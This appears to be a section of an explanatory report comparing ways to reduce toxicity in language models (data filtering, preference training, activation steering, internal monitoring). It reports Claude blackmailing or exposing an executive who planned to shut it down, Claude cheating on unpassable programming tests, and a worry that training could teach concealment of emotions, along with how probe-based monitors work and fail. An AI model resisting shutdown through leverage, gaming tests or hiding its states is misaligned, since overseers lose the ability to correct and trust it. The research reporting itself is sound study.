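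Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour either. In another test, Claude learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Steering Claude slightly towards "angry" made blackmail more common, but steering four times as strong made it less common. The stronger steering led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. If blackmail were the only behaviour measured, this would look like an improvement.

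### Four options compared

Developers can filter the pretraining text, train the model on preferences, steer it while it runs, or monitor the toxicity direction without changing it. The table compares these options by the share of measured toxicity each removed in the experiments covered so far.

| Option | Toxicity removed | Toxicity direction afterwards | Recognition of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
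| Filter the pretraining text | 32% | Probably weaker, but still present | Worse |
| Preference training (DPO) | 50–62% | Mostly intact, but bypassed | Mostly kept, as far as probes show |
| Steering with DSAS | 66–81% | Intact in the weights, suppressed during use | Not measured |
| Monitoring | None by itself | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The filtering figure compares the Harvard team's models trained on data with 0% and 10% 4chan text, before any post-training. The DPO figures come from Yang and colleagues' four models. The models, prompts and classifiers all differ, so the table doesn't prove that steering is better than DPO. Lee and colleagues compared the two in GPT-2 medium at similar perplexity and found that DPO did slightly better, though their steering method was simpler than DSAS.

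The last column matters because an assistant has to understand abuse even if it should never write any. It may have to moderate a forum, or help a teenager work out whether a message from a classmate is bullying. If a model uses the same direction to recognise abuse and to write it, removing that direction could damage both abilities. The best evidence comes from sentiment, where Tigges and colleagues found that a base model became much worse at labelling film reviews when they removed its sentiment direction. For toxicity, Longpre and colleagues found that models pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic content were worse at recognising toxicity.

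Representations of negative emotions may have a similar use. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing all of them could leave a model unable to recognise situations that really are worrying. They did not test this, but they found that Claude's "angry" vector was active while Claude refused to help design features meant to make children addicted. The vector may only reflect the tone of the refusal. Subtracting it and counting how often Claude still refuses would show whether the refusals depend on it.

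Steering only the tokens that the model generates can avoid some of this risk. GAPS shifts only the newest token during generation, so the model can still use largely unaltered activations for the user's message. DSAS can act on every token, and in the banana example its gate responded strongly to the prompt. In a moderation tool, it might weaken the representation of an insult as the model processes it. Perplexity on Wikipedia and MMLU scores would not reveal this damage, so developers should also test whether the steered model can still label abusive comments.

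Sofroniew and colleagues argue that using preference training to stop a model from expressing negative emotions could teach it to conceal them, and that the habit of concealment could spread. This didn't obviously happen in the repair of Gemma with 280 preference pairs, which lowered the internal emotion readings along with the amount of frustrated text. Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest starting earlier, with pretraining text that shows people, and perhaps AI characters, coping well with setbacks.

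Monitoring leaves the model unchanged and triggers a second check when the reading along a direction is high. This adds little for open insults, which a classifier can detect in the reply itself, but it is more useful when the text gives no sign of the problem. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one such transcript, Claude cheated without visible emotion.

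False alarms are the main difficulty. The emotion vectors respond to any character in the text, so an angry customer could set off a monitor meant for an angry assistant. Suppose 1% of replies are abusive, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It then flags 0.9% of all replies correctly and 4.95% wrongly, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. These alarms cover about 6% of replies, which may still be few enough to check a second time. Monitoring also works well with preference training if developers retrain the probe on the finished model and test it again.
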